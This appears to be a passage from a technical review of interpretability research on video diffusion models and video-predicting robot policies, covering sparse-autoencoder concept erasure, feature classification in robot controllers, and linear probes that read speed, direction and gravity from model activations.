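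As direct evidence of monosemantic features, the group reports their purity, the share of a feature's activation that comes from its own celebrity:

$$\text{purity}_k = \frac{\text{Act}_c(k)}{\sum_{c'=1}^{5} \text{Act}_{c'}(k)}$$

Act is feature k's average activation over 100 clips of one person. The selected features average 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the linear autoencoder. This difference is substantial, since a feature that responded equally to all five people would score 0.20. But the leakage penalty trains the features not to respond to the other four people, and the selection rule then picks the features that do this best. The linear autoencoder had no such training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of convolutions from that of labels. The score also covers only five people. A feature that responded to every elderly man in a suit could still score high if only one of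 the five fit that description.

These results are strong evidence that a dictionary can locate a named concept inside a clip and follow it through denoising. The group chose the concepts in advance, and all of them are visible in a single frame, so the results are only weak evidence that unsupervised training would reveal features of motion or physics. Outsiders could examine the context branch, whose individual features have no labels, using the dictionaries for both tasks that the Hugging Face user wxhustc has released in *EraseSAE Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoints*.

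### A dictionary in the text encoder

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, also use a sparse autoencoder to erase concepts from the video generators Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B. They place it in the text encoder, which runs before any video is generated, so its features describe words and do not correspond to particular frames or patches.

The method learns which of the encoder's layers best separates prompts with the concept from similar prompts without it. It then subtracts the concept's features, giving more weight to those that rarely respond to the similar prompts. Each feature's activation is multiplied by its weight and by a strength, usually 10, to get the amount subtracted, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.9 ends up at 3 − 27 = −24. On Wan, this lowered the nudity rate from 67.3% to 11.1%, and the average rate for ten kinds of objects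 from 61.8% to 12.8%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that sparse features work better than a plain steering vector. The sparse features may remove more nudity, but the figures don't show that they do less damage for the same amount of removal. The plain vector left a nudity rate of 24.5% and kept the clips closer to their prompts, with a similarity of 0.199 against 0.175 for the sparse features. When the researchers reduced the strength of their own method to 8, it did worse than the plain vector on both measures, with a nudity rate of 28.4% and a similarity of 0.194.

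### Robot policies that predict video

Some robot controllers predict what the camera will see next as well as what the robot should do. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained TopK dictionaries on four such controllers and on three that predict only actions. One of the four, Cosmos Policy, is a video generator fine-tuned to control robots, so the study comes closest to training a dictionary on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of video world models.

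The dictionaries cover activations at or near the last layer, separately for the current view, the predicted future and the action. Mai and colleagues sort the features into three types. Memorised features respond only in a few episodes or to particular objects. Reactive features respond to what is happening now, such as a grasp, and predictive features carry information about a later state or action. Here are the results for the part of each model that handles the future:

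| Controller | How it uses future prediction | Predictive | Memorised | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | imagines the future, then chooses an action | 53.2% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| VLA-JEPA | only during training | 16.9% | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| FastWAM | only during training | 7.3% | 2.0% | 94.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | predicts future and action together | 5.9% | 80.0% | 3.9% |

In the three controllers without future prediction, at most 1.2% of the features in any part of the model counted as predictive. The large share of predictive features in LingBot-VA fits its design, but such a share isn't needed for success, because LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy both completed 98% of their tasks on the LIBERO benchmark.

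The labels are weak. The researchers inspected 45 features per controller, then trained a classifier on the clear cases to label the thousands that remained. Only 18 of the inspected features were predictive, and none of those came from the controllers without future prediction.

One of its main inputs is also a poor test of prediction. It measures how closely a feature's decoder direction matches activations from later in the episode:

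$$\text{FCS}_j = \text{average over active moments } t \text{ of } \max_{\delta}\, \cos\bigl(f_j^{\text{dec}},\, y_{t+\delta}\bigr)$$

Here y is the activation δ steps later. A feature for a table that never moves will match the later activation as closely as the current one, without predicting anything. The classifier also uses other measures, including how well a feature predicts the robot's next actions, which should identify some of these features.

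Mai and colleagues publish three example features from Cosmos Policy. One is active while the robot grasps an object, another is active while it lifts and carries one, and the third is a memorised feature that appears in only one of two episodes. The examples describe phases of a task. The researchers don't report features for speed, force or direction, and they call their evidence associative because they never change a feature to test its effect.

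*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) is a related study of a robot policy. It uses a dictionary of 2,048 features, trained on 500 attempts at robot tasks, to look for signs of success and failure rather than representations of motion.

WorldModelLens, a software toolkit built by Challagundla and colleagues, may make such studies easier. It runs the same analyses, including three types of sparse autoencoder, on many kinds of world model. Their only full demonstration so far is the attention study of I-JEPA, which has no dictionary results. Their work on Cosmos is still in progress.

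### Reading motion without a dictionary

The best evidence that video generators represent motion comes from linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, fitted to predict a quantity that is already known. Probes can therefore detect only quantities that researchers choose in advance, while a dictionary can find features they didn't think to look for.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to make 200 clips each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects. They added noise to the clips, passed them through Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and fitted probes for quantities such as speed, direction, momentum and gravity. In Wan and CogVideoX, the probes recovered a ball's speed and direction even when the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal. The same kind of probe couldn't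 recover them from the noisy input. Because the network can't create information about the original clip, the input must already contain it in some form, and the network makes it linearly readable.

The information is concentrated around the object. Probes that averaged only the 1% to 2% of tokens on and just around the object did better than probes that averaged the whole clip. Probes could also predict gravity from the activations of a single latent frame, even though measuring gravity in principle requires several moments in time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, they scored 0.41 to 0.81 on the activations of one frame and only 0.07 to 0.12 on the clean latent video.

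If one frame's tokens already encode speed and gravity, an ordinary dictionary could in principle find them, and so could the frame-by-frame convolutions of *EraseSAE*. The labels and temporal loss of *EraseSAE* are therefore bigger obstacles to finding motion than its lack of convolutions across time.

Tokens also carry information about other parts of the clip. Tokens from before a collision contained 51% to 80% as much information about the ball's later speed as tokens from after it. A feature for a fast rebound might therefore be active while the ball is still approaching, and someone labelling the feature from that frame alone would not see the rebound.

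The probes partly carry over to new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues adjusted the scale and offset on ten clips, then tested the probes in scenes with a new background, object, camera angle or number of balls. The median score fell from 0.98 in the original scenes to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, and from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They ran each model's sampler backwards from a real clip to recover the activations the model would have while generating it, and trained probes on every layer. Probes on Wan's smallest model, halfway through denoising, averaged 81% accuracy on two benchmarks. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, averaged 71%, and probes on the compressed clips that the generators work on averaged 50%, the same as guessing. CogVideoX-2B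 and LTX-2B, from the LTX-Video family, also did better than the encoders tested.

Esmati and colleagues argue that adding random noise to a clip, as Kneifl and colleagues do, takes the model off its natural denoising trajectory and weakens the signal. The high scores in the simulated scenes suggest that the weaker signal is tolerable for simple motion, but it could matter more for subtler features.

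Results from game simulators are similar. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang used linear probes to read object positions and scores from two models that simulate Atari games, one of them a diffusion U-Net called DIAMOND. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

None of this means that the models follow physical laws. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read the state of a scene, such as a ball's speed, but don't test whether the model respects the laws that link one state to the next. According to their summary, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026), by another group, attributes violations of physical laws to some attention heads fixing the motion too early.

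### Would a dictionary find the same directions?

A probe can detect speed even when a dictionary would miss it, because the probe needs only one direction that correlates with speed, however little that direction contributes to the activation. Representing such a direction barely reduces a dictionary's reconstruction error, so the dictionary's features may represent colour, texture and position instead. Whitening reduced a similar problem in FLUX, but nobody appears to have tried it on a video generator.

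Results from other models of moving systems are more encouraging. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found interpretable physical features in the weather-forecasting model GraphCast. But GraphCast works with physical measurements such as wind, while a video generator has to infer motion from pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a study of fluid simulators, explains that its features have to capture quantities that change continuously in space and time, whereas most earlier dictionaries were used to find separate concepts, such as objects.

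Sparse codes can handle such quantities if their values vary smoothly. *LpWM* trains a model to predict future states with a sparse code from the start, instead of adding a dictionary afterwards. The set of active features indicates the kind of dynamics, and their values indicate the state within it. For a block on a table, one set of features might mean that something is pushing the block, and their values might track its position. But a model trained with a sparse code can become organised around that code, and nothing in an existing video generator's training encouraged this.

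Dictionary features may also be hard to use for steering. Kneifl and colleagues used a probe to make balls that would have rolled left roll right. This worked better than changing the prompt in all three generators, and pushing in the opposite direction never had this effect, so the models do use something the probe detects. But the probe had a separate vector for every token in the clip. When they added a single vector to all tokens, as one would with a dictionary feature's decoder direction, the steering failed. Adding it only around the object might work, but the object moves during the clip, and no object is visible at the start of denoising.
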